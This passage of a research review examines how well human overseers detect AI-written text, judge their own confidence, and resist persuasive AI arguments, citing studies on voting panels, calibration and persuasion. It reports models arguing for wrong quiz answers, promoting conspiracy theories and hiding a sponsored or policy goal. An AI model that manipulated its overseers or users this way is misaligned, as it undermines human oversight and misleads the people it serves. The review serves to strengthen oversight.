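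Other researchers found no benefit from experience with language models. Hager and colleagues report that in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, neither chatbot use nor self-reported knowledge of language models was consistently related to accuracy. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers of 390 people from the Japanese survey and found that how often people used language models made little difference. They also sorted the judges into four groups by how the judges explained their verdicts, from pure intuition to attention to broader patterns. The last group did best but was still near chance.

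These findings may be compatible, because the kind of experience could matter more than the amount. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day and someone who corrects its prose for a living both count as daily users in a questionnaire. The material matters too, since a persona prompt removes many of the habits that an experienced user would recognise.

Subject knowledge may help less than people expect. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, 35 academics judged pairs of essays and were right in 48 of 69 decisions. Medical experts were right 72 per cent of the time and humanities experts 65 per cent. The study was too small to rule out a large advantage for either group.

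These results suggest choosing judges by testing them on items with known answers instead of asking about their background. But a good score on an old test can be misleading. After three of Russell and colleagues' five sets, Annotator 3 had been right about 172 of 180 articles, which tied for second place among the five readers. In the last two sets, o1-pro wrote the AI articles, and Annotator 3 caught 5 of its 30 ordinary articles and none of the 30 it had written to sound human. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. If the researchers had dropped the weakest reader after three sets, they would have lost Annotator 2, who went on to catch about 88 per cent of o1-pro's articles.

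### When a majority vote helps

Annotator 3's accuracy collapsed in the last set, but the majority still caught all 30 articles that Annotator 3 missed. Voting works this well only under certain conditions.

Suppose that five judges each have the same chance p of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

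The same reasoning applies to larger groups.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 45% | 41% | 16% |

A majority vote amplifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. Five fairly good judges voting together do as well as one very good judge. Readers of AI text typically score about 55 per cent, and five judges at that level gain only 4 points by voting. Judges who are right less than half the time do worse as a group, and a large group of them is almost always wrong. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), individual judges must do better than chance and their errors must not be highly correlated for a majority vote to work well.

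Real judges often make the same errors, because they share the same misleading cues, as readers of the online profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments did. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of n judges is worth if the correlation between any two of their votes is γ:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

This number can't exceed 1/γ, however large the group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same idea to a panel of nine AI judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once.

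You can't tell from the effective number of votes whether a bigger group would eventually get the answer right. According to *Odds Law*, that depends on how often something makes the whole group less accurate than chance. Imagine judges who are right 80 per cent of the time about most texts, but only 30 per cent of the time about the one text in five that contains a misleading cue. Their average accuracy is 70 per cent. Five of them voting would be right about 79 per cent of the time, instead of the 84 per cent the simple formula predicts. With a hundred or more judges, accuracy would level off at 80 per cent, because the majority would be right about every text except those with a misleading cue.

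Russell and colleagues' readers avoided this problem because they looked for different things. One noticed that GPT-4o and Claude kept naming people Emily or Sarah. Others looked at grammar, how well the article flowed, or whether the quotations sounded like real speech. When o1-pro wrote informally, it fooled the reader who relied on formality, but the others could still use their own clues. Given how often each reader caught the humanised articles, a majority vote would have missed about one of the 30 if their errors had been independent, and it missed none. If all five had treated slang as proof of a human author, they would have missed nearly all 30, and adding five more readers with the same habit would not have helped.

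Anyone who assembles a panel of overseers can try to preserve such differences by recruiting people with different backgrounds, giving them different things to check, and collecting their verdicts before they talk to each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* warns that social influence can make correlated errors worse. Panel members who agree on everything may be skilled or may share a blind spot, and only testing them on items with known answers can show which.

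A machine can be one of the judges. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a procedure that accepts a verdict when a human and a machine independently agree, and otherwise decides by majority vote. The choice of machine should depend on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. On Hager and colleagues' conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than people overall, but a persona prompt misled both Claude and people, so adding Claude to a human panel would help least where people did worst. GPTZero would help much more with personas, and people could correct some of its mistakes about ELIZA.

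## Whether judges know when they are wrong

Overseers who send only their doubtful cases to an expert need to feel less sure about the verdicts they get wrong. If they are as sure of their wrong verdicts as of their right ones, the expert sees an arbitrary selection of cases, and if they are surest when wrong, their mistakes are the cases least likely to reach the expert.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

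*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes calibration (how closely stated confidence matches accuracy) from metacognitive sensitivity (how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones).

A judge can be well calibrated without being more confident in right verdicts than in wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose that Ana and Ben each check 100 answers and each get 60 verdicts right. Ana says every time that she is 60 per cent sure. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence can't be used to identify the 40 wrong verdicts. Ben, like an imaginary participant that Servajean and Servajean describe, is 100 per cent sure of every right verdict and 99 per cent sure of every wrong one. He is far too confident, but a manager who knows this pattern can send every "99 per cent" verdict to an expert and catch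 all 40 mistakes.

To measure calibration, researchers often group verdicts by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. The error is 0 for Ana and about 0.40 for Ben. A common measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the probability that a judge was more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ana scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Ben scores 1.

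Servajean and Servajean stress that sensitivity of this kind depends on how well the judge does the task itself, because the judge uses the same evidence to reach a verdict and to decide how confident to be in it. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, an unbiased judge who is right 55 per cent of the time can score at most about 0.54, even when using the evidence perfectly. The limit rises to about 0.63 for a judge who is right 65 per cent of the time and 0.86 for one who is right 90 per cent.

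People who are near chance at spotting AI text can't be expected to know which of their verdicts are right. They could still know that they are near chance, and report 55 per cent confidence instead of 80. They could also avoid being more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, since that takes a misleading cue, not just a lack of evidence.

### Czech readers with and without feedback

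Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested whether people can learn to judge their own verdicts better. They took 672 samples from a Czech collection of many genres, gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each and asked it to continue in the same style. They cut the model's continuation and the human author's to about 100 words each to make pairs of similar texts.

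The 254 participants, all native speakers of Czech, each saw 17 random pairs of texts. For each pair, they said which text was easier to read and which one a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the correct answer after each pair. The others saw their results only at the end.

| | No feedback | Feedback after each pair |
|---|---|---|
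| Correct verdicts | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change in the odds of being right for each extra point of confidence | −13% | +9% (not significant) |

Without feedback, people were least accurate when they were most certain. At a confidence of 7, they were right less than half the time. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct verdict were less than half as high at 7 as at 1, other things being equal.

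Feedback removed this reversal. Among people who felt very sure, those in the feedback group did much better than those in the other group. Comparing the two slopes using their reported standard errors gives a z of about 3.2, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that confidence became a useful guide is weaker. The upward slope in the feedback group was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), so feedback may have only made confidence nearly uninformative instead of misleading.

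Milička and colleagues call the change better calibration. But a point on a seven-point scale isn't a percentage, so we can't tell from their data whether people were overconfident in the strict sense. Feedback changed metacognitive sensitivity by changing which verdicts people felt sure about. It didn't simply make them less confident, since average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

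The readability answers suggest why confidence was misleading. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports that participants found the AI's text easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback weakened this assumption but didn't eliminate it. People without feedback also seem to have expected AI text to be static and formal, like an administrative document. Someone who holds such a belief will feel surest when the cue is strongest, and if the belief is wrong, the verdict will be wrong in those same cases. But readability can't be the whole explanation, because the reversal remains after the statistical model controls for the readability answer.

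A few people in the group without feedback were wrong on most pairs, apparently because they stuck to a bad strategy. Nobody in the feedback group did this. Accuracy in that group also rose during the session, from very roughly 55 per cent at the start to 75 per cent at the end based on the fitted trend, although results were erratic from one pair to the next.

It is unclear how far the benefit extends. All the AI text came from one version of GPT-4o, so participants may have learned that model's writing patterns, which a newer model might not share. The excerpts were short, and most participants were young and well educated, with an average age of 24. Nobody tested them again days or weeks later. Feedback also doesn't always help. Milička and colleagues note that Jakesch's group gave participants immediate feedback in a study of online profiles and saw no improvement. Participants would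 have had little to learn from feedback if the profiles contained few usable signs of AI writing.

### Confident teachers

Teachers regularly read student essays, and wrongly accusing a student of cheating can do serious harm, so they have good reason to know when their judgments might be wrong. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave 89 trainee teachers in Germany and 200 mostly British and North American teachers four essays each, two by students and two by ChatGPT. The teachers judged who had written each essay and rated their confidence from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent (certain).

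| | Trainee teachers | Experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays identified | 45% | 38% |
| Student essays identified | 54% | 73% |
| All essays identified | 49% | 55% |
| Average confidence | 77% | 80% |

Both groups were overconfident by about 25 percentage points or more, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong. Fleckenstein and colleagues consider the experienced teachers' confidence about student essays fairly appropriate because it was close to their 73 per cent accuracy. But these teachers attributed two thirds of all essays to students, so they would have got most student essays right even if they couldn't tell them from AI essays.

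Judges were highly confident when they made their worst mistakes. The researchers had told ChatGPT to write one of its essays badly, and 89 per cent of the experienced teachers took it for a student's work. Those teachers were about 84 per cent sure, as estimated from the fitted model. They apparently knew what a typical ChatGPT essay looked like but not that ChatGPT could write a poor one on request. Every teacher saw the same two AI essays, so the size of the error may be specific to those essays.

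Teachers were also about 9 percentage points less confident when they answered "AI" than when they answered "student". Someone who rechecked only the doubtful answers would mainly recheck "AI" answers, which protects innocent students but lets AI essays through. Overseers could have the same problem if rejecting an output feels riskier than approving it. They would ask for a second opinion on rejections and leave mistaken approvals unchecked.

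The University of California San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that high school teachers who saw a student's essay next to one by ChatGPT told the two apart about 70 per cent of the time, and students did so 62 per cent of the time. People who believed they could spot the chatbot did no better than people who doubted it. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?* cites a 2024 study by Waltzer and colleagues that similarly found that even highly confident judges are not necessarily accurate.

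### Choosing people by their confidence

Milička and colleagues mainly looked at whether confident verdicts were better than hesitant ones, which matters when deciding which verdicts to recheck. The San Diego finding compares people with each other, so it is more relevant to deciding whom to hire as an overseer. Confidence is a poor guide for that purpose too.

In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the four freelancers who performed close to chance reported an average confidence of 4.03 out of 5. The five frequent users of language models, who were right well over 90 per cent of the time, reported 4.39. The two groups differed greatly in skill, but an employer interviewing them could easily miss such a small difference in confidence.

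The skilled readers did become less confident when the task got harder. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was between 4.38 and 4.48 for the first three sets of articles, and fell to 4.21 when they first read articles by o1-pro. Some extra doubt was justified, because one of the five had begun to miss most of the AI articles. But a drop of about 0.2 points is small compared with a failure that large, and an average over five readers can't show whether the failing reader was the one who felt unsure.

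Jones and Bergen had judges in their Turing tests report confidence on a slider, where zero meant a total guess. One judge chose GPT-4.5 as the human with 87 per cent confidence because it had "human vibes". Another, equally sure, chose ELIZA over a person and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." If zero on the slider means a 50 per cent chance of being right, 87 means about 94 per cent. These are illustrations the researchers picked, so they show that confident mistakes happen but not how often.

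At the end, before learning any results, the judges also estimated their own accuracy. These estimates were related to actual accuracy among students (p = 0.03) but not among online participants (p = 0.45). Both results are weak evidence. Jones and Bergen tested many such relationships, so one p-value of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Most people judged only four games, which is too few to measure anyone's accuracy well, so the test could also have missed a real relationship.

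### Pictures and videos

Confidence has been more informative about images than about text. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake photographs as legal evidence, ordinary people were right about 30 per cent of the time when their confidence was 2, and 82 per cent of the time when it was 7. The Czech readers without feedback showed the opposite pattern. The study describes people as well calibrated, but their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points (a calibration error of 0.20). Their confidence is therefore useful for deciding which verdicts to recheck, but not as a precise estimate of how likely a verdict is to be right.

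People who felt more confident about spotting AI-generated portraits were also more accurate, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). The correlation was moderate (0.38 across 1,667 people). Many AI models from June 2026 were badly overconfident at the same task, by up to 29 percentage points. The best models released in July had almost no gap between confidence and accuracy, so a person who uses a model as a second judge should check that model's calibration.

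Pictures and text may differ because a fake image sometimes contains an obvious fault, such as an impossible shadow. A viewer who spots one has good reason to be certain, and otherwise knows the verdict is a guess. Short texts rarely contain such decisive evidence. If this is right, overseers' confidence should be more trustworthy for errors that are unmistakable once noticed, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist, than for a subtly weak argument.

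*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of AI-generated videos, found that people were 62 per cent accurate on average and that those with the lowest scores were the most overconfident. It links this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that unskilled people don't notice their lack of skill. At least part of the pattern is probably a statistical artefact. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so an unlucky score makes a person look more overconfident, and most of the unlucky people are in the lowest-scoring quarter.

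### How AI help affects self-assessment

Overseers increasingly use AI tools in their work, which might affect how well they judge their own performance. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip. Participants could request a plan from ChatGPT, and did so 81 per cent of the time. The researchers had deleted one important step from each ChatGPT plan without telling participants.

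People who requested the plan included the step it left out in 15 per cent of their answers, compared with 30 per cent for people who worked alone. Yet the answers of those who requested it were more complete, covering 55 per cent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27 per cent for those who worked alone. A good draft seems to have made people less likely to think of what it left out, and omissions are among the hardest errors for a reviewer to notice. However, participants chose whether to ask for help, and those who already knew what to do may have been less likely to ask.

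A second experiment removed this problem by assigning the advice to 300 people at random. Seeing the advice made them more confident in both the AI and themselves.

Colombatto and colleagues go further and suggest that AI advice disrupts people's insight into their own performance. Among those who took advice, more self-confident people gave less complete answers. Among those who declined it, more self-confident people seemed to give more complete answers, but the interval was so wide (−1.8 to 6.0, where zero means no relationship) that the result doesn't show they had insight into their performance. The result among advice-takers also has a simpler explanation, which is that confident people copied less of the AI's very detailed plan, so their answers covered fewer steps. That could happen even if everyone judged their own planning ability perfectly.

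A larger experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), found no clear evidence that using AI harms people's ability to judge their own performance. In it, 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Those who had used AI and those who hadn't both slightly underestimated their scores, and the groups didn't differ significantly. Metacognitive sensitivity, where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI only. The interval for that difference runs from roughly 0.04 in favour of AI to 0.14 against it, so a moderate harm is still possible. The result also shows that people aren't overconfident about everything. They may judge their performance more accurately on test questions than on spotting AI text because they have had years of marked practice with test questions.

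People who use AI can also misremember what they contributed. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people produce ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had trouble recalling which ideas and sentences had come from the AI, especially when they had used it for only one of the two. They felt less confident about items that involved AI, but still overestimated their accuracy by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. Someone who signs off a report written partly with AI shouldn't rely on memory to decide which passages need checking.

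### Overseers rarely learn the right answer

The Czech readers corrected their misplaced confidence because a screen showed them the right answer within seconds. Overseers seldom get such quick feedback. An annotator who picks the worse of two answers usually moves on to the next pair without learning of the mistake, and a reviewer who approves a subtle error may hear about it months later or never. The feedback that does arrive can be one-sided, since a developer is likely to complain when a reviewer rejects correct work, but an approved error draws no complaints until someone notices it.

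*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) lists lack of feedback among the causes of shallow self-evaluation when people work with AI. It also describes how quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. An overseer may therefore feel sure because the text was easy to read, and get no feedback to correct that feeling.

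Steyvers and Peters report that feedback and training can improve both calibration and metacognitive sensitivity, so organisations should create feedback where none exists. They can mix outputs with known errors into the normal workload and promptly tell overseers which ones they missed. They should also include correct outputs, or overseers will learn to reject more. Feedback should be based on the correct answer rather than agreement with colleagues, which rewards people for sharing the majority's mistakes. The known errors also need to be replaced regularly as models change. Even so, somebody already knew how to find the planted errors, so success on them may leave overseers too confident about catching other errors.

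Until someone has tested an overseer's confidence in this way, it is risky to use it to choose which cases an expert sees. For the Czech readers who had no feedback, sending the least confident verdicts for review would have left the least accurate ones unchecked, which is worse than choosing at random. The expert should therefore review a random sample of confident verdicts along with the doubtful ones. The expert's answers would show whether the doubtful verdicts are wrong more often than the confident ones, and would give the overseer some of the missing feedback.

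## How far machine-made arguments sway people and whether knowing the source protects them

An overseer who doubts an output may drop the objection if the AI system defends the output persuasively. In persuasion experiments, researchers measure such changes of mind by asking people for their opinions before and after exposing them to arguments from a machine or a person. Most of the topics are political, so researchers often can't tell whether a change was an improvement. But in a few experiments they varied whether the machine argued for something true, and in some they also recorded whether people recognised the machine.

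### AI systems against human persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans hold written debates on topics such as school uniforms against either GPT-4 or another participant. They assigned each person's topic and side at random. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before the debate and straight after it.

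When participants debated GPT-4 and it had their personal details, their odds of agreeing more with the other side were 81 per cent higher (interval 26 to 161) than when they debated a human without those details. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22 per cent higher, and the interval included zero. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. A simpler analysis put the advantage of GPT-4 with personal details at 0.36 points on the five-point scale. The study measured opinions only once after the debate, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

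Salvi and colleagues paid their human debaters the same whether or not they convinced anyone, so the debaters may not have tried very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for succeeding. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to promote either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a human. Claude was about 13 percentage points ahead on the first question, but its lead shrank by about one point with each later question.

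Ordinary online workers may still be weak competition for AI. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy issues. Compared with a non-political chat, random online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, canvassers by 6.9 and debaters by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them, while the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points.

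Most of this effect had faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The immediate effect probably matters more for oversight, because an overseer often approves or rejects an output soon after reading the argument for it.

A meta-analysis seems to contradict these results. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardised effect of 0.02, p = 0.53). An older and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments. It found no difference between AI and humans in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour,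 but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*.

The average was near zero, but Hölbling and colleagues found that results varied greatly between studies, so it doesn't follow that every AI system is about as persuasive as a person. They report that the model, the format and the topic together explained 82 per cent of the variation, but a combination of several factors can fit only twelve results well by chance. Their search ended in May 2025, five of the twelve comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. The 2026 experiments are therefore the better guide to current models in live conversation.

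### Many claims, less accuracy

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI persuaders wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

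The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show that the number of claims alone makes the difference. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" make the difference instead. They found more of these words in Claude's messages than in people's. But AI systems in the 2026 experiments used fewer of them than people did and still won, so extreme words are unlikely to be the general explanation.

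An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent and better prompts by up to 27 per cent, more than the researchers expect from personalisation or larger models. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Accuracy can fall this way without anyone telling a model to lie, which is a reason to worry about models trained to please raters.

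The finding on personalisation conflicts with Salvi and colleagues' result, which came from a much smaller sample. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, also describes mixed results. In one experiment it covers, political messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes worked no better than one good generic message.

### Whether people resist a machine they recognise

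After the debates, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether their opponent was a person or an AI. About three quarters of those who had faced GPT-4 were right, but 48 per cent of those who had faced a person wrongly answered "AI". These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, higher than most of the readers in earlier sections achieved.

People who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who believed they had debated a human, with 37 per cent higher odds of greater agreement (interval 3 to 83). This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign these beliefs. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede when no human is there to see them lose. Alternatively, participants may have found the arguments so good that they concluded an AI had written them, in which case the persuasion led to the guess.

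People can also prefer a machine's reasoning and still recognise that a machine produced it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, is or isn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one explanation in each pair and a student the other, and the researchers had chosen the best student answers. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational and trustworthy, and agreed with them more often. Only seven participants suspected that a machine had written any of the explanations.

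The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked which one. Between 58 and 82 per cent of people chose correctly, depending on the pair, and the average was 71 per cent, or a d′ of about 0.8. GPT-4's answers were somewhat longer, and their higher quality may have helped people identify them. But everyone rated the explanations before learning that a computer had written some of them, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the source would have lowered the ratings. It also measured approval and didn't test whether anyone's moral views changed.

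Researchers can test whether knowing the source reduces persuasion only by randomly assigning what people are told about it. Three experiments did this using only machine-written text. The table shows how much an AI label changed the persuasive effect, in points on a 100-point scale. A negative number means the label made the text less persuasive.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Change in persuasion | Interval |
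|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | No label | +0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | Human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy chatbot | No label | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.1 (90 per cent interval) |
| Ballot and colleagues, COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human label | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 |

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-known policy proposals. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points. The AI label was believed by 95 per cent of those who saw it and the human label by 89 per cent, so the labels did change what people thought about the source.

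The study's title is slightly stronger than its evidence. At the far end of the interval, an AI label would make a message 2.9 points less persuasive than a human label, which is about 30 per cent of the average effect. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe their label, the difference grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063). But that comparison is no longer fully random, because they excluded more than twice as many people from the human-label group as from the AI-label group. The estimated difference between AI-labelled and unlabelled text is almost zero, and this comparison is clearer and matters more for labelling laws.

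Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label in live conversation. Their 1,500 British participants chatted with a model that argued for a policy. Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label added almost no information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether knowing the source weakens persuasion, but it does show that people can be persuaded even when they know they are talking to a machine.

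*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) is the exception, because it found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told it was an AI. The chatbot argued against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that participants believed. Belief dropped by 7 points when the chatbot was presented as an AI and by about 13 points when it was presented as a person. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had used almost the same method on conspiracy theories in general and found that the label made no meaningful difference. To explain the different results, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, or have become warier over time.

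Part of the difference may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. These people made up roughly a third of the group told it was talking to a human, and they may have been the hardest to persuade. If the 87 didn't change their minds at all, the gap between the labels shrinks from about 6 points to less than 2. If they changed as much as people who knew it was an AI, the gap is about 4 points. The label probably has some real effect, but it is likely smaller than the published figure.

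Here the label also made a mostly sound argument less persuasive. People who knew they were talking to a machine ended up believing the conspiracy theory more than people whom the researchers had misled about what they were talking to.

### Disclosing what the machine is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which were to promote a particular policy, use facts and evidence, and hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, half as much as in the others, and people reported thinking of more counterarguments. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the goal from the effect of learning that the chatbot was told to hide it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that such notices may have less effect as people get used to them.

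Shorter notices may not be enough to protect people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports on chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Some shoppers saw "sponsored" labels like those in online shops, which disclose that someone paid but not how the chatbot will promote the product. With these labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored product fell by 5.7 percentage points to 55.5 per cent, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

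General preparation can also help people resist persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model being trained had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded afterwards.

But people can become harder to persuade without becoming better at judging arguments. The role-play lowered persuasion in all three scenarios tested, including one in which the AI made an ethical hotel recommendation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, leading people to see a chatbot as biased made it less effective at changing their mistaken beliefs and slightly lowered their trust in chatbots generally. Overseers who react to a warning by discounting everything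 an AI system says may have changed only their criterion for accepting claims.

### Sound and misleading persuasion

Someone who changes their mind because of a good argument hasn't made a mistake. In the best-known example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and answer each person's reasons with evidence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that belief fell by about 21 per cent and was still lower two months later. An overseer who could not be persuaded by evidence would be of little use, since many correct outputs look wrong until someone explains them.

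Persuasion harms oversight when false claims move the judge as much as true ones. The judge's final view then depends on which side the machine took and how well it argued, and gives no extra evidence of which side was right. To measure this, researchers need questions with known answers and machines that argue for the truth in some cases and against it in others. Liu and colleagues' quiz can show whether persuasion harmed people's judgment, but the experiments by Salvi, Gallegos, Rauchfleisch and their colleagues can't, because they asked about policies rather than questions with known answers.

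Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. The fall was larger than the rise, but people who start at 70 per cent have less room to rise than to fall, so d′ gives a fairer comparison. In the table, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm.

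| Persuader | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Human | 62% | 22% | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 18% | 1.06 | 0.40 |

By this calculation, Claude's arguments didn't change how well people told right answers from wrong ones. They only made people more willing to accept whatever answer Claude promoted, and human persuaders had the same effect to a lesser degree. This is very close to the harmful case. However, the figures come from group averages. Liu and colleagues' separate figures for how often people followed Claude imply a somewhat higher d′ of about 1.3, so the arguments may have carried a little useful information.

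With these accuracy figures, Claude's arguments would still raise the quiz takers' average score if it promoted the right answer more than about 55 per cent of the time. But when it promoted a wrong answer, they would choose the right one less often than they would have alone.

There is some sign that people learned during the quiz. With each question, they became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong suggestions, while their acceptance of its right ones hardly changed. After people saw Claude argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed its suggestions 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model's arguments. People who spot an error may simply be more sceptical to begin with, but that explanation is less likely because there was no such drop with human persuaders.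 Overseers can learn this way only from errors obvious enough for them to notice.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A fact-checking program rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. Participants started near the middle of the 100-point belief scale, so their belief had similar room to rise or fall. The table shows how far it moved.

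| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. People rated the misleading version higher for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. But large shifts were more common when the unrestricted model argued for the truth, with 16 per cent of people moving by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

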